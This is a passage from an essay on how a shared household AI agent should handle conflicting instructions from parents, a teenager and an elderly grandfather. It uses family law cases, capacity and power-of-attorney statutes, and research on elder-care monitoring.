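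If only the adults have agents, Ana's and Ben's agents might agree to turn Mia's phone off at 22:00. Both parents would have consented, but neither agent would have had a reason to find out that Mia's study group meets online until 22:15. Her parents could set up a third agent to argue for her, but they would be its principals and could switch it off if it argued effectively against what they wanted.

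## Divide authority by subject: parents and children

If Mia's parents can switch off an agent that argues for her, it protects her only on matters where they don't much mind losing. The fourth position gives her some decisions of her own. No one in the house has general authority over anyone else. Each person decides the matters that are theirs alone, and co-owners decide together about what they own. Parents share authority over their child, but only on some subjects, and that authority shrinks as she grows up.

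An agent working this way first determines whose decision a request concerns. Ben can move his dentist's appointment even if Ana objects. Ana and Ben may both limit Mia's phone use, but neither may limit the other's, even if the family shares one contract.

### The case for dividing authority

The earlier positions all needed some division by subject to give sensible answers. Even joint consent depended on a list of shared matters.

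Dividing authority also leaves the agent fewer conflicts to judge. If Karl alone decides about the pills, the agent doesn't have to weigh anyone else's instructions about them. The two owners decide about the savings, and the two parents decide about the phone. Disputes between the owners or between the parents are still hard, but the agent no longer has to consider Karl's opinion on screen time.

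Nobody has to lose on every subject, either, as Mia would at the bottom of a ranking. She may lose the argument about her phone and still decide how to spend her allowance. A bad decision-maker also does less damage. If Ana turns out to be careless with money, her carelessness doesn't put Karl's pills at risk, because she has no power over them.

A ranking also can't easily reflect a child growing up. If Mia is fourth at eight, she will still be fourth at seventeen unless the family promotes her over one of the adults. Dividing authority by subject lets her parents hand over one subject at a time, perhaps her clothes at twelve and her bedtime at sixteen.

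### How the law stopped ranking spouses

Germany and Louisiana both once let the husband decide, so Ben would have prevailed over Ana. From 1900, section 1354 of the German Civil Code gave a husband "the right to decide on all matters concerning the joint marital life", in the translation published by the City of Mainz. His wife could refuse to comply only if his decision abused that right, an exception that a household agent with a sole administrator does not give Ben.

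The West German constitution's guarantee of equality between the sexes took full effect in 1953. According to the *Germany Parental Responsibility National Report*, this made the Civil Code's provisions giving parental authority to the father unconstitutional. Legislators had to replace them, and many wanted to keep as much of the husband's priority over his wife as they could. The 1957 reform gave fathers the final say over the children, and it almost gave husbands the final say over married life as well. An earlier draft of the rule on children had required the father to consider the mother's view before deciding.

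The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this "paternal casting vote" on 29 July 1959. Erna Scheffler, the first woman on the court, announced the ruling because the court's president was ill (German History in Documents and Images, *A Legislative Milestone*, 1959). Van Rahden argues in *Demokratie und väterliche Autorität* (2005) that the judges' reasoning suited a public that increasingly rejected the idea that fathers had a natural right to give orders.

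A casting vote is about the mildest way to rank one parent above the other, since it matters only once they have failed to agree. An agent that consulted both parents about Mia and then always sided with Ana would in effect give her a casting vote. The ruling shows that consulting the other parent first doesn't make the two equal. It doesn't make Ana's casting vote unlawful, because the court objected to a law that gave the vote to men, whereas Ana would have it because she set up the account or because Ben agreed.

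Louisiana kept its ranking for longer, and *Kirchberg v. Feenstra* (1981), which FindLaw reproduces, shows how a husband could use it. In 1974 Joan Feenstra filed a criminal complaint accusing her husband, Harold, of molesting their daughter. From jail, Harold hired a lawyer, Karl Kirchberg, and signed a $3,000 note for the fees, secured by a mortgage on the home he and Joan owned jointly. State law made him "head and master" of their joint property, so he didn't need her consent. She learned of the mortgage only in 1976, when Kirchberg threatened to foreclose unless she paid.

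The US Supreme Court held that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Kirchberg had argued that Joan could have taken steps to stop her husband from mortgaging the home without her. The Court replied that the "absence of an insurmountable barrier" doesn't make a discriminatory law constitutional. The Constitution restrains states, not household software, but companies are likely to make Kirchberg's argument about their settings. If the agent lets Ana spend joint money by default, telling Ben that he could have found the right menu and turned that off is a poor answer.

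By the time of the ruling, Louisiana had replaced the husband's power with a division by subject. Either spouse could manage or dispose of community property, which belongs to both, without the other's agreement. Both had to agree to sell, lease or mortgage real estate, though a spouse could give up the right to be asked. If Ana and Ben's savings were community property under those rules, Ben could pay the roofer by himself but couldn't mortgage the house by himself to raise the money.

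For ordinary spending, though, letting either spouse act alone gives the advantage to whoever acts first. If Ben plans to pay on the 1st, Ana can move the money into another account on the 31st. Removing the ranking made the spouses equal but didn't settle what should happen when they disagree.

### Courts that stay out of a marriage

American judges have sometimes refused to decide that. In *McGuire v. McGuire* (1953), a Nebraska Supreme Court case, Lydia McGuire, 66, asked for money from her husband Charles, who was nearly 80 and had been known for his frugality even before they married. He owned land worth about $84,000 and $104,500 in government bonds. Their farmhouse had no bathroom or kitchen sink, and the furnace hadn't worked properly for five or six years. She had asked for a new furnace, but he thought the old one was satisfactory. He had bought her one coat in about four years.

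The trial court gave Lydia $50 a month, let her charge household repairs and furniture to Charles's credit, and ordered him to buy a car with an effective heater within 30 days. The Supreme Court of Nebraska reversed all of it because the couple still lived together. It held that a family's living standards were "a matter of concern to the household", even though Charles's attitude left "little to be said in his behalf". The judges also noted that Lydia had some money of her own.

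Because Charles held nearly all the money, leaving the matter to the household let him decide it. Justice Yeager pointed out in dissent that Lydia could have won support if she had moved out, and saw no reason to treat her worse for staying. A wife too ill to leave would have had no remedy. But Yeager would not have upheld the whole award. Yeager thought a court could order enough money for Lydia's support but couldn't tell Charles which car to buy.

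An agent could apply Yeager's distinction to the heating dispute. It could refuse to let the house get cold enough to harm Karl, whoever pays the bill, and let the family choose any temperature above that.

In *Kilgrow v. Kilgrow* (1958), the Supreme Court of Alabama considered a dispute between parents over their seven-year-old daughter's school. Jack and Christine Kilgrow were married, lived together and belonged to different churches. Jack wanted their daughter, Margaret, to return to Loretta, a school run by his church, and Christine wanted her to go to a public school. According to Jack's petition, which Christine disputed, he drove the three of them into town on the first day of term, and when he got out to fetch Margaret from the back seat, Christine slid behind the wheel and drove away with her.

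The trial judge heard roughly ten witnesses and ordered Christine not to interfere. The judge treated a father's decision about schooling as correct unless the mother could prove otherwise, which was another casting vote. The Supreme Court of Alabama dismissed the case without choosing a school. It said courts step in where parents have failed, or where a home has broken up and somebody must have custody. Neither had happened here. The court didn't want to "sit in constant supervision over a household", and it thought an order might itself break up the marriage, since the losing parent would have to live with it every day.

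A household agent can't stay out of the dispute the way a court can. A court that dismisses a case has nothing more to do with the family, but the agent still controls the phone at 21:00, and the family bought it in large part to supervise the household. The court's worry about daily defeat applies even more strongly to the agent, because if it enforces Ana's bedtime, Ben will watch it overrule him every night.

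After the dismissal, Margaret still had to go to some school, and without a court order, the outcome could depend more on which parent could block the other's choice than on either parent's reasons. Jack had a written agreement, made before the wedding, that the children would be "baptized and educated" in his religion, but the court said it had no bearing on whether judges could hear the case. An agent following a couple's written rules may enforce promises that a court would not.

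### When one parent may act alone

England and Germany both treat parents as equals but have opposite default rules. In England, section 2(7) of the *Children Act 1989* provides that each person with parental responsibility "may act alone and without the other (or others)". The subsection's only exception is for other enactments that require more than one person's consent. In practice, however, parents usually need to agree on important matters such as the choice of school. Child Law Advice's *Parental responsibility* says that everyone with parental responsibility should be allowed to take part in such decisions, but leaves day-to-day decisions to whichever parent has the child at the time.

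Section 1627 of the German Civil Code requires parents to exercise their authority by mutual agreement for the child's best interests and to try to agree when they differ, according to a law firm's glossary entry, *Parental custody (elterliche Sorge)*. If they can't agree on something of considerable importance to the child, section 1628 lets a family court give the decision to one of them. The court chooses the parent but doesn't decide the matter itself, as Horndasch explains, and it also encourages the parents to settle. Horndasch adds that section 1628 has become much more important because about 80% of parents keep joint responsibility after separating.

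Once parents live apart, agreeing on everything becomes impractical, and section 1687 separates everyday matters from major ones. The advice site betanet lists major matters that need both parents' agreement, including where the child lives, schooling, religious upbringing and non-emergency medical procedures. Its rule of thumb is that a decision is everyday if the parents can quickly undo it and major if undoing it is very hard or impossible.

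Neither country's rule settles when Mia's phone should go off. Under English law, Ana can turn it off at 21:00 and Ben can turn it straight back on. German law requires them to agree, and a court would be unlikely to treat two hours of phone use as important enough for section 1628. The English practice of leaving daily matters to the parent who has the child helps when only one parent is home. If Ana is away for work, for example, the agent can follow Ben's 23:00 limit. The practice does not resolve the disagreement when both parents are home.

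The rules are more useful for surgery. Suppose a surgeon offers to straighten Mia's nose during the summer holidays, with no medical need. Mia wants the operation, Ana agrees and Ben doesn't.

| | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Phone at 21:00 or 23:00 | Either parent may act alone, so each can undo what the other did. | The parents must try to agree. |
| Surgery on Mia's nose | Section 2(7) doesn't itself require Ben's consent, but he should have a part in an important decision. | Both parents must consent, because it isn't an emergency. |
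| If they still disagree | Either can ask a court. | A court can give the decision about the surgery to one parent. |

An agent could act sensibly in both countries by dividing the task. Booking a consultation is easy to undo, so the agent can do that at Ana's request alone and tell Ben the date. Sending the signed consent form is the decisive step, so the agent should wait until both parents agree. Waiting would not forbid the operation, since Ana could still take the form to the hospital herself.

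One parent's instruction should usually be enough for ordinary matters. If Ben asks the agent to sign Mia up for swimming, it can presume that Ana agrees, because most parents would find it absurd if both of them had to approve every swimming lesson. The agent must stop presuming this as soon as it learns that she objects. It can't presume her agreement about the phone, because it already has her instruction on file.

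Betanet's rule of thumb works well for single acts but less well for habits. It correctly treats posting a photograph of Mia online as a major decision, even though posting takes a second, because nobody can reliably get the picture back. Each late night with the phone is easy to reverse the following evening, but a year of them may deprive Mia of a good deal of sleep and lower some of her grades. If the agent classified each night separately, it would miss that the small decisions had added up to a large one.

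### A casting vote for one decision

Section 1628 falls between the Alabama court's refusal and the old paternal vote. One parent gets the final say, but only over a single matter and only after a court has looked at it. According to stark-familie.info, a Frankfurt court ruled in 2019 on a dispute much like the Kilgrows', over the choice of elementary school. It held that one parent should be given only that decision, not authority over school matters in general. The parent who chose the school would have no extra say over homework, class trips or the next school.

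The family could build the same limit into the agent. If Ana and Ben agree that Ana will decide about the surgery, the agent should record a permission that covers only that decision and ends once she has made it. Software tends to grant broad, lasting authority instead, because making someone an administrator once is easier than creating a narrow permission each time.

The German method gives the judge more influence over the result than it appears to. If Ana wants the operation and Ben doesn't, a judge who picks Ana has in effect approved the operation. The same is true of vaccination, which German parents have also gone to court over. Choosing the parent is still different from choosing the treatment when plans can change, since Ana might hear something at the consultation that leads her to say no. But an agent that knew what both parents wanted when it picked one to decide couldn't honestly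 tell the other that it had stayed neutral.

This method also works badly for continuing disagreements. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, describes section 1628 as giving one parent a one-time power, for example over a choice of school. For a general and continuing dispute, it points to another provision, which lets a court transfer all or part of parental custody to one parent, a drastic remedy for a quarrel about a phone. Household agents will mostly meet continuing disputes, because a standing instruction raises the same question every night.

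### Is Mia a principal?

The Kilgrow opinion describes what Margaret's father wanted, what her mother wanted and what the trial judge thought best for her, but not what Margaret wanted. At seven she might not have had a view on church schools that deserved much weight, but even if she did, there was no obvious way to consider it in her parents' legal dispute.

German lawmakers later tried to give children a larger role. A committee report to the Bundestag, the German parliament, supported a bill that replaced the term *elterliche Gewalt*, parental power, with *elterliche Sorge*, parental care. The bill emphasized that children become more responsible for their own lives as they mature, and it was meant to involve them more when courts established the facts. The English term "parental responsibility" has a similar purpose. Child Law Advice says it is meant to draw attention to parents' duties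 toward a child more than their rights over the child.

If a parent's authority exists for the child's benefit, there is less reason for it as the child becomes able to judge that benefit. A 15-year-old is well along that path and not at the end of it, so no single label suits her. For each subject, the agent has to know whether Mia may instruct it, whether it must merely look after her interests, or both:

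| Subject | Mia's position | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Homework reminders | Principal | Follow her instructions, and not take over if she ignores a reminder. |
| Her allowance | Principal, up to what she has | Buy what she asks for, within limits both parents have set. |
| Phone at night | Beneficiary, whose views the parents should hear | Tell both parents about the study group that ends at 22:15. |
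| Surgery on her nose | Both | Send no consent form unless she wants the operation too. |
| The family savings | Beneficiary | Mention the leak above her bed when it asks about the roof. |
| Heating | Both | Count her request, but not as heavily as a medical need. |

This table is a proposal, and parents could reasonably move some of the rows. I expect the least argument about surgery, because few people would defend an agent that booked an elective operation for a teenager who said no. The agent should not book it if she refuses, even if both parents insist, and it needs more than her agreement to go ahead. Who may read her health questions is a separate matter, because a parent's authority to decide about a subject doesn't automatically include a right to read everything the child says about it.

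The legal basis for treating Mia as a principal is weak because she generally can't appoint an agent for important matters. Her instructions may have force only because her parents allowed them. On a strict reading, Ana and Ben are the only principals and Mia uses the agent by permission, so either parent could cancel her control over her homework reminders in the middle of an argument about something else. If the family wants her to have authority over a subject, the family should say how that authority can be withdrawn. For example, both parents might have to agree and give a reason, which the agent would show her.

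Someone also has to decide when Mia is ready for more authority. Her parents know her best, but they may keep control too long because they like having it. The agent sees only part of her life, so it would be presumptuous for it to judge her maturity. If her parents set a date in advance, neither they nor the agent has to decide during a dispute. For example, Ana and Ben could agree now that Mia will set her own phone hours from her sixteenth birthday unless they both object.

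At 15 she needs her parents' permission and has to wait if they disagree, but under that rule, their disagreement would leave her free to go ahead at 16. The rule would also give her a reason to keep them disagreeing, as teenagers already do without AI.

### Teenagers in AI products

Companies have given more attention to the difference between a teenager and an adult than to the difference between two parents. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17. The principles commit ChatGPT to putting a teenager's safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encouraging support from people offline, being open about what to expect, and treating teenagers as neither small children nor adults.

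The principles call for extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual roleplay, dangerous activities and body image. If there is imminent risk, ChatGPT urges the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line. If Mia asked it about nose surgery, the principles on body image could affect the answer, whatever her parents thought of the operation.

So the company also has some authority over her. This is easy to defend when her safety is at stake, since neither Ana nor Ben should be able to turn off a warning about suicide. It becomes harder to defend as that authority covers more subjects. Reasonable parents disagree about what a 15-year-old should read about sex, for example, but the company has one policy for all of them.

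OpenAI's parental controls let parents tailor ChatGPT for their teenager, and the company has extended its protections to group chats, its Atlas browser and its video app, Sora. The announcement encourages parents and teenagers to talk to each other about AI, but it doesn't mention parents who disagree with each other. If Ana wants a stricter setting than Ben, it doesn't indicate whose choice should apply.

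A shared agent also complicates age checks. OpenAI was starting to introduce a model that predicts a user's age, so that it could apply its teenage safeguards to accounts predicted to belong to minors. When the prediction is uncertain, the account defaults to the under-18 version, and adults can verify their age. This makes sense for an account with one user, but an account shared by a 79-year-old and a 15-year-old has no single correct age. Mia loses the safeguards if the system treats the account as an adult's, and Karl gets advice meant for a teenager if it doesn't. The agent would need to recognize who is speaking each time, or each member would need a separate login.

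On 1 December 2026, Google introduced Ask Family Link, an assistant powered by its Gemini model. In *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*, Brooks (2026) says parents can adjust settings, understand their children's screen time and get tailored guidance by asking it.

Easier controls help when the parents agree, since a parent who can't find the right menu may give up and leave the default in place. But they could make a disagreement worse. If two parents have access and the latest request takes effect, each can undo the other's limit with one spoken sentence. The old menus took more effort, which may have prevented a few quarrels. When Ben asks for a change, a conversational tool could tell him that Ana set the current limit on Sunday and ask whether he has talked to her. The tool would only need to remember who chose the setting, without judging what bedtime is right.

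### When subjects overlap

Dividing authority by subject works best when a request involves only one subject, but family requests often involve several. Suppose Mia's school offers a $900 trip to Spain. The trip is part of her education, so her parents share the decision. The money would come out of the joint savings, for which Ana has set a minimum balance. The deadline is Friday, and Mia may have to miss a medical appointment to go. If the family had put Ben in charge of education and Ana in charge of money, both could claim the decision.

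One solution is to require agreement from everyone whose subject the request touches. That protects each person's authority, but it gives more people a veto, and most large decisions require joint consent again. Another is to let whoever has authority over the main subject decide. The agent then has to judge what the trip is mainly about, and whoever worded the request first has an advantage. Ben will ask it to "register Mia for a school activity", Ana will ask it not to "spend $900 we don't have", and both descriptions are accurate.

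The parts can sometimes be separated. Ben could decide whether the trip is good for Mia, and Ana could decide how much money is available. The agent would then register Mia if the school accepted installments that kept the balance above the floor. This respects both Ben and Ana, but it lets Ana stop anything that costs money. In many families, control of the budget would become control of most other subjects, much as it did for Charles McGuire.

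The agent also has to classify each request before it knows whose instructions to follow, and it can get this wrong without anyone noticing. If it received 30 requests a day and assigned 98% of them to the right subject, it would still misclassify about four a week. Most of these errors would be harmless, such as filing a birthday present under groceries. But if it treated a consent form as routine school paperwork, it would send the form on one parent's word without applying the rule about surgery.

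A company selling the agent in several countries has the same problem on a larger scale. If the family moved from London to Berlin, the default for two parents would change from acting separately to acting together, even though their wishes had not changed. The company could adopt the stricter rule everywhere for decisions that are hard to undo. That would be safer for most such decisions, but it would let one parent hold up treatment that English law might allow the other to arrange alone. The agent should at least tell the parent seeking treatment that it is waiting because of its own settings, and that the law may not require it to.

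When the agent is unsure which subject a request falls under, it has good reason to ask. Asking is easier here than in most disputes, because Ana and Ben may well agree on whether the trip to Spain is a matter for both of them even while they disagree about going. The agent should keep their answer for the next school trip. It should also show them the list of subjects from time to time, because a list they wrote when Mia was 15 will be wrong in places by the time she is 17.

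## Elderly relatives: when a family member may decide for another adult

Ana and Ben will lose their authority over Mia when she becomes an adult, but Ben doesn't gain authority over his father, Karl, as Karl grows old. At 79, Karl has the same legal power over his own affairs that he had at 49. Ben may know more about Karl's medicine than anyone else in the house, and he may worry about him the most, but neither gives Ben a right to decide for him. Ben can get that right only from Karl or through the law, usually from a court.

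### The presumption of capacity

In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that adults have the capacity to make their own decisions. Nobody may treat Karl as unable to decide until they have tried all practicable steps to help him, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that he can't. If he does lack capacity, whoever acts for him must act in his best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would work.

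An assessor judges whether a person can make a specific decision at a particular time, as Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* guidance explains. This includes asking, among other things, whether the person understands the decision and why they need to make it. Karl might be unable to follow the terms of a loan but still able to decide about a tablet that makes him dizzy. He might also be able to make a decision in the morning that he can't make at night. An agent can help by reading a leaflet aloud slowly, or by asking again after breakfast.

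The American *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute for states, takes a similar approach to money. Apart from cases such as a person who is missing or in prison, it defines incapacity as being unable to manage property or business affairs because of an impairment in handling information or making or communicating decisions, "even with the use of technological assistance". So a diagnosis alone doesn't make Karl incapacitated, and neither does needing software to keep track of his bills. A good household agent might therefore help him stay legally in charge for longer.

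### How authority passes to someone else

A relative can get a formal role in three main ways, though the last of them leaves the decisions with Karl:

| | Power of attorney | Guardianship or deputyship | Supported decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | Karl, while he has capacity | A court | Karl, who chooses his supporters |
| When it starts | On signing, unless he names a later date or event | When the court's order takes effect | When he asks for help |
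| What it covers | Whatever the document grants | Whatever the order grants | The kinds of decision he wants help with |
| Who reviews it | A court, if somebody entitled to ask does so | The court, and in England also the Office of the Public Guardian | This varies by country |

American statutes call the person who holds a power of attorney an "agent". The English word, attorney, avoids confusion with the software.

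Some people want a power of attorney that starts only if they lose capacity, often for privacy. The Uniform Act favors one that starts immediately, on the reasoning that anyone Karl would trust later should be trustworthy now. If he does choose the delayed kind, he can name the person who will judge his capacity. The Act counts corporations as persons, so he could in theory name the company that runs his household AI agent, but that would be unwise. If he names no one, a physician, or in some states a psychologist, must determine in writing that he has an impairment of the kind the Act describes.

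A power of attorney doesn't expire just because time passes, and a newer one doesn't cancel an older one unless it expressly revokes it. These rules suit standing grants of authority better than letting the latest message override earlier ones. If Karl has given Ben authority over his bank account and later authorizes Ana to sell his car, Ben keeps his authority over the account.

Karl's spouse, descendants, caregiver and several others may ask a court to review what his attorney is doing. If Karl objects, the court must dismiss the request unless it finds that he lacks the capacity to revoke the power. The Act gives fewer people the right to see the accounts. Ben must keep records but, unless the document says otherwise, has to show them only to Karl, a court and a few others, such as a guardian or a welfare agency. An assistant that sent the whole family a monthly report on Karl's spending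 would give them more information than the Act entitles them to.

Guardianship is for people who can no longer make their own decisions and, in many cases, never appointed anyone to make them. American courts appoint guardians and conservators. The English Court of Protection appoints deputies, who may be relatives, friends or professionals, according to East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005*. If Karl already had an attorney, the Uniform Act would let the attorney continue alongside the new guardian unless the court decided otherwise. This rule was meant to discourage relatives from seeking guardianship just to take control from the person Karl had picked.

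With supported decision-making, Ben might go through a cardiologist's letter with his father, Karl, and help him write down his questions, but Karl would still make the decision. Such help can turn into pressure. A household agent could also pressure Karl, for example by repeating a reminder every ten minutes until he gave in.

### When two helpers disagree

Suppose Karl has a daughter, Lena, and wants her and Ben to share the job. In England he can appoint them jointly, so that both must agree, or jointly and severally, so that either may act alone. He can also require agreement only for some decisions, such as selling property.

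If someone names two people in a power of attorney, section 111 of the Uniform Act lets each act independently unless the document says otherwise. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) adopted the same default. The official comment on the model Act advises against naming two people, because they may do inconsistent things with the person's property and, once the person can't supervise them, "vie for control" of the person as well as the money. Requiring them to agree makes the power harder to use. The comment recommends naming one attorney, with another to take over if the first can't serve.

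Now suppose Karl can no longer manage his money. Lena tells the agent to pay the deposit on a care home, Ben tells it to buy a stair lift, and Karl can't afford both. Lena and Ben both have valid authority. Ana and Ben's dispute over their joint savings was similar, but this money is all Karl's, so the agent should try to find out what he wanted before it looks for a compromise.

Section 114 likewise requires Ben and Lena to follow Karl's reasonable expectations as far as they actually know them, and otherwise to act in his best interest. No clause in the document can remove this duty. If Karl told the AI agent last spring that he wanted to stay in the house as long as he could get upstairs, and agreed that it could tell his attorneys, it should show that instruction to both of them.

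The instruction might not settle everything. Lena could say that Karl can't get upstairs if he needs a lift, and Ben could say that he can if he has one. But they would then be arguing about what Karl meant, and he may still be able to tell them that even if he can't manage the payment.

### Best interests, or will and preferences

Putting Karl's wishes ahead of his interests takes a side in a larger dispute. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, interpreted the article as ruling out most of the English approach.

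The committee objects to testing people's mental capacity and removing their right to decide if they fail. It argues that such tests discriminate against disabled people and claim to measure "the inner-workings of the human mind", which nobody can do accurately. It says states should provide support instead. If significant efforts still don't reveal what someone wants, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the person's best interests.

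States must also abolish substitute decision-making, not just offer support alongside it. The comment listed three features of such systems: they remove a person's legal capacity, even for one decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will; and decisions follow an objective view of the person's best interests. In 2018 the United Nations issued a correction that replaced the "and" joining these features with "or", so a system with any one of them counts as substitute decision-making. As recently as 2025, the committee criticized Finland for the large number of disabled people under guardianship, according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

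The committee has a good point about families, since a worried son will nearly always conclude that taking the pills is in his father's best interests. If Karl spent his life refusing medicine that made him dizzy, he shouldn't have to take it just because he can no longer argue effectively against it.

The usual reply is that some decisions can't wait. If Karl is lying on the kitchen floor and can't speak, an ambulance crew has minutes to decide and no time for significant efforts to discover his wishes. If he never mentioned the subject, the best interpretation of his will is a guess about what most people would want, which is close to a judgment of his best interests. The legal scholar Paul Skowron notes that the committee gave little guidance on its standard and warns against treating the "best" interpretation as simply the true one. But if accuracy isn't the whole test, the interpreter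 has some of the discretion that the committee disliked in the old standard.

Karl's wishes can also be clear but rest on a delusion. Suppose he has taken a tablet willingly for ten years and now refuses it because he believes Ben has poisoned it. A best-interests decision might override his refusal. The committee insists on a person's right to take risks and make mistakes, and on respect for their decisions even in a crisis. But respect for Karl's will doesn't by itself determine whether the preference he held for ten years or the one he has today should count.

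A household agent can avoid much of this dispute because it shouldn't be treating anyone. On either view, it should help Karl understand and should find out what he wants. Both views also allow it to call an ambulance for a man who doesn't respond and hasn't refused one.

### What older people and their children want

Berridge (2019), in *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree*, interviewed 18 women who received Meals on Wheels and 10 of their adult children about location tracking, home sensors and web cameras. The children liked all three more than their mothers did. They also underestimated how well their mothers understood the devices and how much it mattered to involve their mothers fully in the decision.

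*Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* (Tian, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 26 people living in Europe, all only children with parents overseas, mostly in China. Many thought a parent's refusal should outweigh any benefit to health, but a few would install devices secretly if a parent were very ill or they thought it necessary. One participant suggested that a parent who refused might only be afraid of being a burden. That is sometimes true, but a son or daughter who reasons this way can take any refusal as consent.

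Older people aren't generally hostile to sharing data, though. Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues (2025), in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, surveyed 112 Americans aged 50 and over between 2018 and 2022. About 81% said they would regularly share data from camera-free home sensors with their family, but in discussion sessions participants worried a great deal about privacy and losing their independence. The participants were mostly college graduates and familiar with technology, so the 81% may be higher than it would be among older Americans as a whole.

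People seem to care more about controlling care technology than about how much data it collects. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 825 American adults, including 201 who were worried about their own memory. Most rated all five proposed ways of controlling the technology as very or extremely important. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) proposed a household agent with a slider that sets how much it does by itself, from 0 to 100%. One older participant wanted reminders but still wanted to "do things myself". A slider would suit that person well, as long as the family knew who was allowed to move it.

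Families can also ask about a relative's preferences early. *Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, 2024) describes a web program that takes people with mild Alzheimer's disease and a care partner through decisions about such devices. In a pilot with 29 pairs, the care partners knew the other person's preferences better afterwards, and each pair produced a written record of them. An attorney who must follow someone's known expectations could use such a record.

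### Why the agent shouldn't diagnose from its logs

An accurate log can still mislead. For *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) put 33 sensors in the apartment of a healthy 81-year-old woman and gave her a smartwatch. For three months, a language model turned the data into a daily summary for her son. She had about an hour to delete sentences before each summary went to him.

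She complained at first that the summaries were inaccurate, but when the researchers went through several days with her, they found only one factual error. The summaries bothered her because they made it "look like I do absolutely nothing". She walked her dog three times a day, but the sensors were all indoors, so the model wrote mostly about her kitchen. The researchers then gave the model details of her routine, which helped until it reported an afternoon nap on a day when she was at the doctor's. The model had apparently filled a gap with what she usually did.

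This was one pair who got on well, and the researchers used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model. A better model might not have invented the nap, but it would still have had little information about what she did outdoors.

The record from Karl's dispenser has similar gaps. If a compartment stays shut, he may have forgotten the pill, taken one from an old packet, or been told by his doctor to stop. An open compartment doesn't prove that he swallowed the pill. The household also collects this evidence only about Karl. Ben may forget his own tablets twice a week, but no dispenser records it, so only his father looks forgetful.

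Even a perfect log of missed doses wouldn't show whether Karl understood what he was doing. An agent using a recent model could question him, and might judge his understanding quite well. But finding him incapable could shift power from Karl to Ben, and the agent takes instructions from both of them, so a doctor, a court or someone Karl has chosen should decide whether he is capable. If the agent notices a change in Karl, it can tell him and offer to book an appointment.

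### Three versions of Karl's pills

In the simplest version, Karl has capacity, so the agent should follow his instruction to tell nobody about a skipped dose rather than Ben's instruction to report each one. The law presumes that Karl has capacity, so the agent needs no evidence of it. It can remind him, explain what the drug is for, and ask whether he would like Ben or his doctor to know. Ben's age, his worry and his payment for the subscription don't change this. The agent should tell Ben that it doesn't report on another adult's medicine without that adult's agreement, so that he doesn't take its silence to mean Karl hasn't skipped a dose. It should give everyone the same answer, so that the answer doesn't reveal Karl's request.

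In the second version, Karl's capacity fluctuates. Infections sometimes leave him confused for a few days, but between them he thinks as clearly as ever. It is best for the agent to ask him during a clear period what he wants it to do when he is confused. He might say, "If I miss my heart pill two days running and don't answer you by noon, tell Ben." The agent can check both conditions without judging his capacity. This also fits the UN committee's view that a person should decide when an advance instruction takes effect and state that in the instruction, instead of leaving it to a capacity assessment.

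If Karl cancels the arrangement at three in the morning, the agent would normally follow his latest instruction, but it can't tell whether he has changed his mind or is confused. Karl can plan for this in advance too, perhaps by having a cancellation take effect only if he repeats it the next afternoon. If he has made no such plan, the agent should keep asking him in simple terms and offer to contact his doctor. A missed dose alone doesn't entitle it to tell Ben, though signs of immediate danger would justify calling for emergency help. If Ben says that Karl can't currently decide about the pills, the agent would need a recent professional assessment of Karl's ability to make that decision, and Ben would still need the authority to make it for him.

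In the third version Ben holds an active power of attorney, but the Uniform Act excludes health-care decisions. An ordinary financial power lets Ben pay the pharmacy but not order reports on his father's doses. For that he would need a separate health-care power, which usually takes effect only when the person who granted it can't make the decision. The assistant therefore needs to know what the document covers, whether it has taken effect, and whether Karl has revoked it.

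Banks face the same problem when a stranger presents a power of attorney. If the Uniform Act covers that power, it lets the bank rely in good faith on a document that appears to be notarized, and ask the stranger to certify the facts under penalty of perjury. The company behind the agent could ask for similar proof of a health-care power and have a person check it. The company should also tell Karl that Ben has presented the document, since Karl may dispute it or want to revoke it.

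If the health-care power of attorney is valid and in effect, Ben may receive the information he needs to make the decisions it covers. That might be a message about missed heart pills, but not a transcript of everything Karl has asked about his health. Ben should also take account of what his father wanted, and Karl's instruction to tell nobody is evidence of that. The instruction doesn't necessarily forbid every message, because Karl may have meant it to apply only while he could look after himself. Before Ben turns the reports on, the agent should show him the instruction, its date and any reason Karl gave, unless Karl asked the agent to keep those private even from the person holding his power of attorney.

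## Choose what is best for the household in total

Dividing authority by subject settles who decides about Karl's pills, but not who decides about the thermostat, because the temperature affects all four people. Supporters of aggregation think the agent should choose the option with the best total score for the household instead of asking whose decision it is.

The earlier positions mostly ignore how much people care. Under joint consent, Ana's veto works the same way whether a payment would mildly annoy her or keep her awake at night. A total reflects the difference, and it can favor a compromise that nobody requested. Suppose the agent has scored three ways of handling the roof deposit, leaving out Mia and Karl for simplicity:

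| Deposit paid | Ana | Ben | Total | Total if Ben's scores count three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| $4,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

With equal weights, paying half has the highest total score. Ben's score of 6, for example, means that he values a guaranteed half deposit exactly as much as a gamble with a 60% chance of the full deposit and a 40% chance of none. The agent could find this out by offering him such choices.

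Mia and Karl could have columns too. Over a year of small decisions, each member could expect to get their way on most of the ones they cared a lot about.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

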